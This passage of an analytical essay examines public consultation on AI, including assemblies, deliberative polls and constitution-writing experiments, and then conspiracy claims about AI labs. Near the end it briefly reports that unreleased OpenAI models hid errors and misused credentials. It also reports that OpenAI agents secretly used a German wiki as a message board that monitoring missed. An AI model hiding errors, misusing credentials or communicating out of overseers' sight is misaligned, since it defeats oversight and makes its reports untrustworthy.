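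Some members arrived without knowing what a large language model was, while others worked with AI every day. Al Hleileh, who runs Civic Marketplace and spoke to the group, was impressed that they asked what happens to residents' data when a supplier is sold, and who is accountable when an algorithm influences a permit decision. These are good questions, though his praise deserves some caution because it appears in an article that his company supported.

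The discussion of errors is better evidence. One group proposed that the county stop using any system that an audit finds wrong more than 15 per cent of the time, and others wanted a limit closer to 5 per cent. Neither limit makes much sense for every system, since a mistake in a training video is less serious than a mistake on a 911 call. But the assembly went on to recommend that the county classify systems by risk and use the classification to decide how often to audit them, which is close to what a specialist would advise.

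Some members also changed their minds. Hillary Moralez, who had hoped to "basically just stop everything", came to see that AI was useful for translation. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who favoured AI, said he had begun to weigh its social effects. A reporter quoted these two, and without surveys before and after, it is hard to say how typical they were. *A New Way to Hear from the Public* quotes Jillian Youngblood, the director of Civic Genius, who thought it a good sign that different groups produced similar ideas from the same information. It may be, but the ideas could also be similar because every group received the same briefing.

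Members had less control over the agenda. Jessica Rhodes, who worked at an elementary school, complained that facilitators steered the group away from the environmental effects of data centres. Youngblood replied that they had to concentrate on what the county controls. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations in their spare time, and after some argument the facilitators put them in an appendix. The members also never heard from the county employees who would have to follow their rules. The county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence, although Nate Nehring, one of the two councillors who sponsored the resolution, had suggested sending people from the IT department. It was a strange way to protect independence, because members could have questioned any employee they distrusted.

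The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* shows that the council had promised only to receive the recommendations. It received them in July, and Richmond's (2026) *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* reports that it recognized the members' work. Councillors told KNKX that they would consider turning the recommendations into law, but so far there is no sign that they have. Local legislation is slow, so this isn't yet a failure, but the best American example of an assembly on AI has had no confirmed effect on policy.

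### Deliberative polls and Meta's Community Forums

A deliberative poll surveys a sample of people, briefs them, has them discuss the issue in small groups, and then surveys them again. Participants don't have to agree on anything. The organisers look at how answers change, usually in comparison with a control group that answers both surveys without joining the discussion. This gives much better evidence of learning than an assembly's final report.

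Since 2022, Meta has used the method in its Community Forums, which it runs with the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, the method's developer. The largest forum, on bullying and harassment in the metaverse, Meta's name for its virtual worlds, had more than 6,300 participants from 32 countries, according to the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*.

In October 2023 Meta asked the public what principles should guide how AI chatbots deal with their users. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its online panels in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and about a third said they were interested in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and kept the rest as controls. 1,545 people took part, and 1,108 controls completed both surveys. Over one weekend the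 participants considered 38 proposals, each with arguments for and against. They met by video in small groups, where software managed the queue to speak and encouraged quiet people to join in, and then questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other.

| Country | Participants | Share of those invited | AI has a positive impact, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 31.7% | 77.6% | 81.7% |
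| Germany | 402 | 40.0% | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 414 | 44.0% | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 393 | 40.6% | 49.8% | 54.4% |

Participants became more positive about AI in all four countries, and the share who had used a chatbot rose by between 7 and 12 percentage points, so a sceptic might see the weekend as advertising paid for by Meta. But participants also learned about some of AI's flaws. Agreement that chatbots reproduce the biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in Spain and the United States. People who had used chatbots and people who hadn't also moved closer together on most proposals, as one would expect if they were listening.

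A more serious problem is that the sample seems to have overrepresented people who use chatbots. About 60 per cent of the American participants had already used ChatGPT or something like it, whereas the Pew Research Center found a few months later that only 23 per cent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. Chang and colleagues nevertheless call the sample highly representative and say that the results apply to each country's whole population. The organisers weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, but this can't correct for an interest in chatbots. Nor can the control group, since its members had also said they wanted to take part. Comparing the groups therefore shows only how deliberation affects people who are willing to deliberate. Since people who had not used chatbots tended to be more cautious, the forum probably understated the public's caution.

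Most participants would let a chatbot use past conversations to improve its answers as long as it told people so, according to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024). A second forum on generative AI, in October 2024, asked 887 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey about AI agents, which act on a user's behalf as well as answering questions. They also supported memory, again with controls. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* adds that they liked human-like agents that respond to emotional cues and preferred agents tailored to their culture over a standard one.

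Meta says it has acted on some of this. Its most specific example is mute assist, a tool that automatically detects speech in public virtual worlds. Meta says the metaverse forum played "a direct role" in adding it. Meta's *Our 2023 Community Forum on Generative AI* makes the larger but vaguer claim that the results helped shape some of the company's most basic design choices for chatbots, including what a chatbot may remember and what control users have over it.

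That second claim is hard to assess because participants endorsed something Meta already had good reason to build. Remembering users and adapting to them makes a chatbot more useful, and it also suits a company that earns its money from personalised advertising. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the participants' opinion made a difference. The test would be whether Meta complied when a forum told it not to do something profitable. After criticism from stakeholders, Meta promised to publish more about how it uses the results. A useful disclosure would include the recommendations it rejected and why.

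### Newer polls on agents and on state law

In November 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a forum for Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Cohere, a Canadian AI company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India considered how companies should build and use AI agents. Academics and campaign groups, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, checked the briefing materials for balance.

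Participants were happy to give agents low-risk tasks but wary of letting them handle medical or financial matters. They became more open to these uses if the agent had to protect privacy or get the user's approval before finishing. They also wanted an agent to ask about their cultural norms instead of guessing. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* says that an agent should not guess these norms from location or language. These are sensible conditional judgments, and an ordinary poll question such as "Do you trust AI agents?" would have missed them.

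Four months later, Meta's summary, which it updated in March 2026, still named no product that any of the companies had changed. Meta explains elsewhere that its forums often address long-term questions, so the results may influence several decisions over time. That is reasonable, but it makes the claim of influence hard to disprove. The lab has planned another forum for 2026 with more companies.

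A month before the forum on agents, the lab had used the same method on an act Colorado passed in 2024 to regulate algorithms that make or influence important decisions about people, for example in hiring, housing and health care. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed the act's provisions, with control groups of 273 and 67 respectively. If half of a random sample of 52 supported a provision, the true level of support could easily be anywhere between 36 and 64 per cent.

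The poll was supposed to help shape regulation while Colorado was still arguing over how to implement its act. But the new recommendations that Birkeland (2026) reported in March came from a policy task force. Legislators didn't have to consult the poll, and it isn't clear that any of them did.

Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Artificial Intelligence Deliberative Experiments* lists a more encouraging case from Taiwan. In March 2024 the digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, texted 200,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. About 450 people then discussed online how to deal with fraud and false information, including advertisements in which AI imitates a celebrity. They supported making online platforms verify their advertisers' identities. That summer the legislature passed an anti-fraud law requiring this.

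Tang presents this as proof that deliberation can be fast and effective. It was fast, but the participants probably strengthened a policy that was already on its way, because the public was angry about the advertisements and the ministry that convened the discussion wanted to act. Their support still mattered, since large platforms could otherwise have claimed that the rule had no public backing. Unlike the conveners of the polls in Colorado and at Meta, the ministry could propose legislation and was waiting for the answer.

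### Asking the public how a model should behave

In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI both tried consulting the public on how their models should behave. Deciding this is a frontier lab's central task, and none of the consultations described above addressed it.

Anthropic trained its Claude models with a "constitution", then a list of principles the model used to judge and revise its own answers. Anthropic's staff had written it, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In the Collective Constitutional AI experiment, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to write one instead. They used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on other people's. Users don't reply to one another, so it isn't deliberation in the usual sense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers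 removed irrelevant and duplicate statements, kept those with broad agreement across groups that tended to vote differently, and rewrote them in the form training required.

The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about half, and put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The researchers trained one model on each. The model trained on the public's constitution did about as well on tests of language and mathematics and showed less bias on a test that covers nine kinds of social prejudice. Landemore takes this as evidence that public input can make a model better as well as more legitimate. The results support her view only modestly, because a single bias benchmark covers very little of what people want from a model, and the researchers made many small choices between the votes and the finished text.

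The experiment had a small but definite effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this work. But in January 2026 it published a quite different constitution, which explains how Claude should act and why. Landemore observes that a small internal team wrote it with advice from Claude and some outside experts. Anthropic did not ask the public to take part, although a thousand people had shown in 2023 that they could do the job.

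OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme funded ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop ways of collecting public views on how AI should behave. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes one team's method. Participants answered open questions and voted on each other's answers, and an algorithm searched for answers supported by people with different views. GPT-4 turned these into draft policy clauses. Experts and members of the public then revised the draft, and a final group voted on it.

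They tried the process on what an AI assistant should say about medical advice, vaccines and wars. Between 75 and 81 per cent of Americans in the final samples supported the resulting guidelines, including at least 70 per cent of Democrats and of Republicans. The process took about two weeks and cost around $10,000. The agreement on vaccines is striking because many people distrust official sources on the subject. The method may partly explain the agreement, since the algorithm searches for statements that few people object to, and a guideline can win wide support by leaving out points that would divide people.

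Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it fell far short of what OpenAI's reach could support. OpenAI did set up a small team on what it calls collective alignment. In August 2025 the company reported that it had asked more than 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible answers to sensitive requests, and had compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The rankings mostly matched the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted changes, adopted some and set others aside, including one that would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences.

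This is probably the clearest case of public input changing the rules for a frontier model. OpenAI also published what it had turned down, which is more than Meta has usually done. But participants ranked answers to requests that OpenAI had chosen, without discussing them with anyone, and OpenAI decided which disagreements mattered. That is L1, or advice, on Ovadya and colleagues' scale.

In the largest exercise so far, Anthropic had an AI interviewer ask nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, how they used AI and what they hoped it would do for them. The interviews took one week in 2025. An interviewer that can ask follow-up questions gets fuller answers than a tick-box form, and including another ten thousand people costs almost nothing. But everyone interviewed already used Claude, and nobody heard an opposing argument, so the results record people's experiences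 and wishes without testing them.

No person could read 81,000 interviews, so a model has to summarise them. Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, warns that such summaries tend to overstate agreement and omit unusual opinions. If 200 out of 10,000 comments on a transport plan are about one immigrant neighbourhood, a model may file them under "community impact", where readers are unlikely to find them. It may also give more weight to the phrasing of majority-language speakers, a particular risk with interviews in 70 languages. Weinberg suggests showing participants how the system classified what they said and letting them correct it. Anthropic could easily have done this using the same interviewer.

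### Sending an AI agent to speak for you

In November 2026, researchers at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which each person had an AI agent that interviewed them and then argued on their behalf with other people's agents (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*). An agent doesn't get tired and can attend a hundred meetings. The researchers suggest it could also discuss technical matters that would take a person weeks to learn, or confidential ones that a lab won't show to the public.

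The researchers first ran 1,000 simulated discussions in which agents representing invented Americans wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. The discussions produced some inventive ideas, such as protection for agents that report the misconduct of others. But every group agreed as soon as the software allowed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied with the results. Such easy agreement seems unrealistic, and the researchers apparently thought so too, because they switched to a task that forces people to disagree. The new task was to divide a budget between four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another.

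A further 5,947 simulated discussions tested what gives an agent influence. Influence was measured by how close the group's final budget came to the one wanted by the person the agent represented. If that person wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences would be 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Subtracting half of that total from 100 gives a similarity score of 80 out of 100.

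People got closer to what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Stating their preferred numbers also helped, and honest numbers worked better than exaggerated ones. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, while those built on Mistral Large had less. Telling an agent to argue from logic instead of personal stories made no significant difference. Influence therefore depended partly on things unrelated to the merits of a case, such as speaking order and which company's model a person had. This also happens in human meetings, but there the others can at least see who is talking too much. If people learn that long-winded, stubborn agents get results, they will ask for them, and those who don't know this will lose out.

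The researchers then recruited real people through an online research platform, with quotas for age, gender, race and politics. Of the 814 who finished, they excluded 68 for failing an attention check, which left 746. Each person went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic in AI safety:

- In direct discussion, the person debated the budget with four AI agents, which played invented characters.
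- In representation by an agent, an AI agent interviewed the person and then debated for them.
- In the single-AI process, one model interviewed the person and wrote the budget by itself.

People liked direct discussion best, rating it 7.6 out of 10 on average, followed by representation at 6.9 and the single AI at 6.1. The main result is that representation closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure depends on the measure used, as the table shows. The table gives effects in standard deviations, and its last two percentages are calculated from the published effects.

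| Measure | Agent compared with single AI | Direct discussion compared with single AI | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness, after each process | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |
| Satisfaction, after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparing all three at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | about 58% |
| Satisfaction, during each process | 0.08 | 0.20 | about 40% |

The agents did well on every measure, and on fairness they were statistically indistinguishable from direct discussion. But 68 per cent is the highest of the three figures for satisfaction, and the agents recovered rather less when people had tried all three processes and compared them side by side.

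A bigger difficulty is that each person who took part "directly" was the only human in a discussion with four AI agents and a fifth that drafted the policy. One participant said it was hard to keep up with the agents. This is very different from a citizens' assembly, where a software engineer might hear something unexpected from a nurse. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the value of meeting other people an agent would recover. Participants split evenly when asked to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, but they had to imagine the human discussion.

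Satisfaction doesn't guarantee good judgment either. Participants shifted their own budgets by an average of 15.4 percentage points after direct discussion and 13.9 after sending an agent. The difference is small but statistically significant, and it suggests a weakness of delegation, since people who send an agent may keep opinions they would have dropped in a discussion. This matters more if the aim is to find out what people would think with more information than if it is to represent what they think now.

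The researchers suggest letting agents see confidential material, but this would make delegation harder to trust. If an agent sees a lab's security plans and then changes its position, the person it represents can't find out why. She has to trust the agent, the lab that showed it the plans and possibly the lab that built it, and the two labs might be the same. Most participants said their agent had represented them accurately, but 80 per cent were at least moderately worried that others might manipulate such a system. One wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." People with a favourable view of AI were more satisfied with all three processes, so agents may appeal least to those who already distrust the labs. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation instead of replacing it, and their results support that advice.

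### What changed as a result

People in these trials dealt competently with questions about AI when they had time, arguments on both sides and a definite choice. They distinguished risky uses from harmless ones, and many revised their opinions. But most participants were volunteers with an interest in the subject, and most questions were about the use of AI, not about how dangerous a new model might be. None of the trials asked people to judge a training run, so there is no evidence here that the public would fail at it, though a lab could fairly say that judging how a chatbot behaves doesn't prepare people for that harder task.

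There was enough time to consult the public. Konya and colleagues wrote and tested a policy in two weeks, and Anthropic interviewed nearly 81,000 people in one week. At that speed, a panel could have told Anthropic what safeguards it wanted for the next model well before the six-week delay ended.

In the successful cases, the convener wanted the answer and could use it. Taiwan's ministry could propose a law, Meta could add a tool, and OpenAI could edit its own document, though each remained free to ignore the result. Weinberg notes a common complaint that people deliberate and make recommendations, then get an opaque response or none, and suggests that organisers publish what became of each recommendation. Snohomish County could do that for 35 recommendations on a single page. It would take a frontier lab little more effort, and would at least let participants see whether their time had been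 worth it.

| Type of question | Trial | Participants | Documented effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local: a county's own use of AI | Snohomish civic assembly, 2026 | 40 selected, 29 voted | Council recognised the work; no known adoption |
| State or national: rules for using AI | Deliberative poll on Colorado's act, 2025 | 254 | None known |
| State or national: rules for using AI | Taiwan's deliberative poll, 2024 | About 450 | A law with a similar rule followed within months |
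| Product: virtual worlds | Meta's metaverse forum, 2022 | More than 6,300 | Mute assist, according to Meta |
| Product: chatbots and agents | Meta's forums, 2023 and 2024 | 1,545 and 887 | Meta says the 2023 results shaped memory and user controls |
| Product: agents | Industry-wide forum, 2025 | 503 | No product change named |
| Frontier: a model's values | Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 | One principle for Claude 3 |
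| Frontier: a model's values | OpenAI's Democratic Inputs, 2023 | Ten teams, each with its own participants | A team at OpenAI to continue the work |
| Frontier: a model's values | OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | More than 1,000 | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Frontier: what people want from AI | Anthropic's interviews, 2025 | Nearly 81,000 | None known |
| Frontier: priorities in AI safety | Google DeepMind's experiment, 2026 | 746 | None; a test of the method |
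| Frontier: whether and when to train or release a model | None of these trials | None | None |

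## Conspiratorial views about AI companies and governments

Anyone who consults the public about frontier AI will meet people who think that the labs, the government or the campaigners are secretly working against everyone else. Before deciding whether to exclude them, a convener must decide who counts as a conspiracy theorist. This is difficult because philosophers disagree about what a conspiracy theory is, and some of the people who make such claims about AI hold high office or work for AI companies.

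### What counts as a conspiracy theory?

In 1999 the philosopher Brian Keeley defined a conspiracy theory as an explanation of a historical event in terms of the secret actions of a fairly small group. Many true accounts fit this definition, including the usual account of Watergate, in which President Nixon's aides covered up their part in a burglary. Keeley found nothing in the definition that makes such theories irrational. M R. X. Dentith and David Coady hold that people should judge each theory on its evidence, a view called particularism. Coady compares the label "conspiracy theory" to "heresy" in medieval Europe, because the authorities can use it to dismiss an opinion without answering it.

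Quassim Cassam defended the opposite view, generalism, in a 2019 book. He accepts that conspiracies happen and that historians write about them. But he reserves the capitalised term "Conspiracy Theory" for theories that are, among other things, speculative, amateurish and contrary to the obvious explanation, and that serve mainly as political propaganda. He argues that such theories are very unlikely to be true, so people can reasonably be suspicious of them as a class.

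Both sides accept that Watergate was a real conspiracy and doubt that NASA faked the moon landings, so their dispute is narrower than it looks. Someone has to examine the evidence for a theory to find out whether it is speculative, so Cassam's approach requires what the particularists already recommend. But the particularists face the problem that nobody has time to examine every theory, and a doctor who has heard forty bad theories about vaccines can reasonably expect the next one to be bad too.

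The choice of definition matters a good deal to a convener who wants to exclude conspiracists. In 2003 Coady proposed that a conspiracy theory must also contradict the official account of events. The table gives judgments on how all three definitions apply to four people who might want a place on a panel.

| Person and claim | Any explanation by a conspiracy (Dentith) | Must contradict the official account (Coady, 2003) | Must be speculative and amateurish (Cassam) |
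|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor in 1925: the makers of leaded petrol are covering up its dangers | Yes | Yes | No |
| A woman today: the labs and the government have secretly agreed to hide what models can do | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| President Trump: there is a conspiracy against AI | Yes | No, because his account is the official one | Arguably |
| A lawyer for OpenAI: rivals secretly fund the company's critics | Yes | No, because there is no official account | Probably not |

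A rule against conspiracists would exclude all four people under Dentith's definition, along with any historian who accepts the usual account of Watergate. Under Coady's definition, it would exclude the doctor but not the president, although a convener looking for knowledge would want the opposite. Under Cassam's, the convener could exclude the woman and perhaps the president, but only after examining their claims, at which point it could answer those claims instead.

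The neutral definition is therefore the most useful for describing these claims, provided it requires the secret plan to work against somebody's interests. Without that condition, it would also cover harmless plans such as surprise parties.

### Hidden capabilities and secret deals

RAND's *The AI Conspiracy Theories Are Coming* (2023) predicted that AI would attract conspiracy theories, mainly because people can't see why a model gives the answer it does and because AI comes from large companies and government agencies that many people already distrust.

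One common claim is that labs hide what their models can do. Labs do have models that outsiders can't try. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which models had misbehaved during training or testing, for example by hiding errors and misusing credentials. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* that the incidents involved unreleased models. The public therefore learns about some abilities late and from the company that built the model.

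A lab earns money by selling access to its models and attracts investors by showing what they can do, so hiding a finished ability for long would lose it a lot of revenue and investment. Someone who believes that a lab has secretly had a superintelligent system for years has to explain why it let its competitors keep up. Secrecy is more plausible for a dangerous ability, such as finding security flaws, which a lab might have good reasons to withhold.

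The woman in the table instead claims that the labs and the government are hiding these abilities together. Companies and governments have kept secrets together before. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 revealed PRISM, a programme through which the US National Security Agency had for years obtained users' data from Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others. Officials and AI executives also meet in private. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reports, citing an anonymous source, that Trump and Sam Altman met privately in September at a Republican convention in Dallas.

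The same article reports that the Pentagon had tried to label Anthropic a security risk and that the government had temporarily banned one of its more advanced models. This would make a general agreement difficult, because the two sides would have to be staging an expensive quarrel. A secret arrangement between one company and one agency is much easier to believe, since PRISM was made up of such arrangements, but the woman would still need some evidence of it.

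### Are the safety warnings a plot?

Another claim is that AI companies invent or exaggerate the dangers of their products. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) describes several versions. In one, the warnings are advertising, because a model capable enough to kill everyone must also be capable enough to do office work well. In another, they distract people from present harms such as plagiarism. In the most popular version, the companies seek regulatory capture, through rules so strict that only a few large firms could comply.

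Powerful people have made this claim, including Trump's adviser David Sacks, who publicly accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture. ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes a milder charge he made on a podcast in July 2026, while arguing against treating Chinese open models as stolen property. He said Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", which could be true of almost any company, even one with no secret plan.

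Alexander thinks the plot theory is clearly false. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe and permanent. Some people have also given up money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it.

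The dates are also evidence against the claim that AI companies invented the danger. Dario Amodei was debating the risk of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped to get them to cooperate. When he called for labs to slow down together in September 2026, he had been proposing some form of this for nine years.

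This is strong evidence that the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can still propose rules that suit their companies. The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. A law requiring a $5 million audit may force a small lab to close while hardly affecting a large one. People can find out whether a proposal favours large labs by reading it and seeing whom it exempts, without knowing anyone's motives.

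Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". This is an argument against the capture theory, though he probably did not intend it as one. If the rules would ruin the companies, Sacks is wrong that their leaders proposed them for commercial advantage.

### Who pays the critics?

People on several sides of the argument believe that somebody is secretly directing their opponents. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk and facing criticism from small nonprofits over its plan to become a more conventional business. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that in August OpenAI served two subpoenas, one on Encode, an AI policy nonprofit, and the other on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin. The Midas Project, another critic, received a nearly identical one.

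The Decoder quotes OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary as saying that the groups kept avoiding the question of "who is really funding them". Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, called the subpoenas a routine part of the Musk case. According to The Decoder, he said Encode had taken Musk's side early on, and that OpenAI was looking for conflicts of interest or ties to competitors.

Encode's support for Musk in court gave OpenAI some reason to ask about a connection, but it isn't evidence that Musk paid for the support. OpenAI asked for documents about Musk and Meta, and Calvin had none, according to a *San Francisco Standard* report cited by Gizmodo. Calvin told the newspaper that OpenAI seemed unable to believe that Encode's staff simply cared about the issue. His word doesn't settle the matter for every group OpenAI approached, but OpenAI made the accusation and so had to support it.

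In one respect, OpenAI behaved better than most people with a conspiratorial theory, because it used subpoenas to test its suspicion. But a small nonprofit needs a lawyer to answer a subpoena, and the cost may discourage criticism whether or not the suspicion is correct.

Similar accusations spread in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel found that Coxon had belonged to a network of people worried about AI before he joined the labs. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) concluded that the resignation seemed to be part of "a well orchestrated media manipulation strategy", though he thought Coxon's fears were heartfelt. If Goertzel is right, Coxon planned an announcement and his friends helped publicise it, as campaigners normally do.

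Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, made the opposite accusation. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), he collected more than 10,000 posts on the social network X that attacked safety campaigners and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Each became much more common straight after Coxon's resignation. Many of the most active accounts had links to the White House, industry-backed political groups or the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

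These links are worth knowing about, but they don't show that anyone gave orders. Coxon's posts had 173 million views, so people who disagreed with him would probably have responded at the same time without coordinating. Johnston also found that some prolific critics had no known ties to the industry. He concedes that well-funded groups promote concern about AI too, and that they deserve scepticism.

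President Trump made the broadest accusation. On September 14 he called the idea that AI might destroy humanity "a HOAX" and said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres that pleased only China. ABC News also quotes his claim that the administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. In the posts quoted in the article, he doesn't name any conspirators or say what Anthropic had done. Two weeks later he signed the White House Accord with Amodei and other executives.

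A simpler explanation for opposition to data centres is that most Americans don't want one nearby. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 61 per cent of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July opposed "the construction of new data centers" in their area, up from 49 per cent in the spring. Among Republicans, 54 per cent were opposed. Campaigners may have contributed to the increase, but persuading people in public is not a conspiracy.

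### The slowdown lawsuit

On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California, seeking to represent all paying subscribers in the country. Their central allegation is that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

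The plaintiffs say the coordination took place largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis responded publicly. They allege that it began to take shape by July, when senior employees of several labs signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. They also think the danger is real. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies control its safety.

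These allegations are unproven. American antitrust law forbids "conspiracy" in restraint of trade, but such a conspiracy doesn't have to be secret, and most of what the plaintiffs cite happened in public. The dispute is about whether the executives made an agreement or only expressed similar opinions. American courts don't treat similar behaviour by rivals as enough to prove an agreement. However, in Amodei's essay, he asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety, so he evidently saw a legal risk. Altman replied that the companies needn't wait for an exemption to start work on reassuring one another. A court can order the companies to produce their private messages, which might show whether there was an agreement.

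### When suspicion was right

Suspicion of an industry is sometimes justified, as it was with leaded petrol. In the early 1920s, engineers at General Motors found that a lead compound, tetraethyl lead, stopped car engines from knocking. The company could patent this use of lead, whereas anyone could make ethanol, a safer additive already used in other countries. In 1924, General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey set up a company to sell the compound as "Ethyl", leaving lead out of the name.

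That October, five workers died after exposure to the compound at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, and dozens more went to hospital, some delirious. The producers blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. They also denied that a good alternative existed, although their own researchers had studied ethanol. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed.

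He was right. The industry paid for most of the research on the subject for the next forty years and used it to answer critics. The United States began to phase out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Researchers have since linked leaded petrol to lower intelligence in children and to high blood pressure. Particularists can fairly use this case against anyone who would dismiss all claims of corporate cover-ups. But the critics in 1925 could point to dead workers, a known poison and a working alternative, as well as a motive. Henderson was also an expert, so Cassam would not have counted him as a Conspiracy Theorist.

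OpenAI has concealed an incident too, though one with much smaller consequences. In May 2026 its AI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it as a message board, making 15,000 or 18,000 posts or edits, depending on the report. No monitoring system alerted the public. *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026) explains that two outside researchers found the messages by searching the open web.

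Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident', calls for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks and kept it secret while it dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. On September 5 the company confirmed the incident and said it was "past time" to define standards for reporting such behaviour. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, notes that the European code of practice, which OpenAI had signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly count as either. OpenAI may therefore not have broken any rule. Eleven days after confirming the incident, it disclosed the six others and introduced a new reporting process, according to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six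 new safety incidents*.

Someone who said in August that OpenAI was hiding something would have been correct, but only by luck if her sole reason was that companies always lie. The two researchers, by contrast, had thousands of messages to show. The incident is evidence that a lab would hide an embarrassing failure, but much weaker evidence that labs and governments are jointly hiding what models can do.

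### How common are these beliefs?

In August 2025, the American polling firm Change Research asked 1,590 registered voters to rate each of "a list of statements that some people believe and others do not" as completely true, mostly true, mostly false or completely false, or to say they weren't sure. According to the firm's *Beyond the Fringe*, 52 per cent believed that big technology companies secretly coordinate to silence conservatives. None of the survey statements in the report was specifically about AI.

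The firm published a second summary, *The New American Mythology*, which gives different figures for the same survey.

| Statement | *Beyond the Fringe* | *The New American Mythology* |
|---|---|---|
| The CIA has assassinated foreign leaders (or had a part in it) | 82% | 70% |
| The moon landings never happened | 22% | About a third |
| The Earth is flat | 23% | One in ten |
| Mass shootings are staged | 10% | 38% |

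Differences in wording might explain some of these gaps but are unlikely to explain the one for mass shootings, so relying on any single number would be unwise. Such surveys also tend to exaggerate belief, because some people agree with whatever they read and others answer as a joke. Some of the statements are also close to the truth. In 1975, a US Senate committee documented CIA plots against foreign leaders, so a person who agrees with the statement about such plots may know about the documented cases.

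Change Research's survey shows that believers differ from one another. It put 36 per cent of voters in a group that distrusts every institution, including scientists. Another 36 per cent believed many of the theories but still trusted scientists and academics. A convener who excluded both groups would turn away many people willing to listen to an expert.

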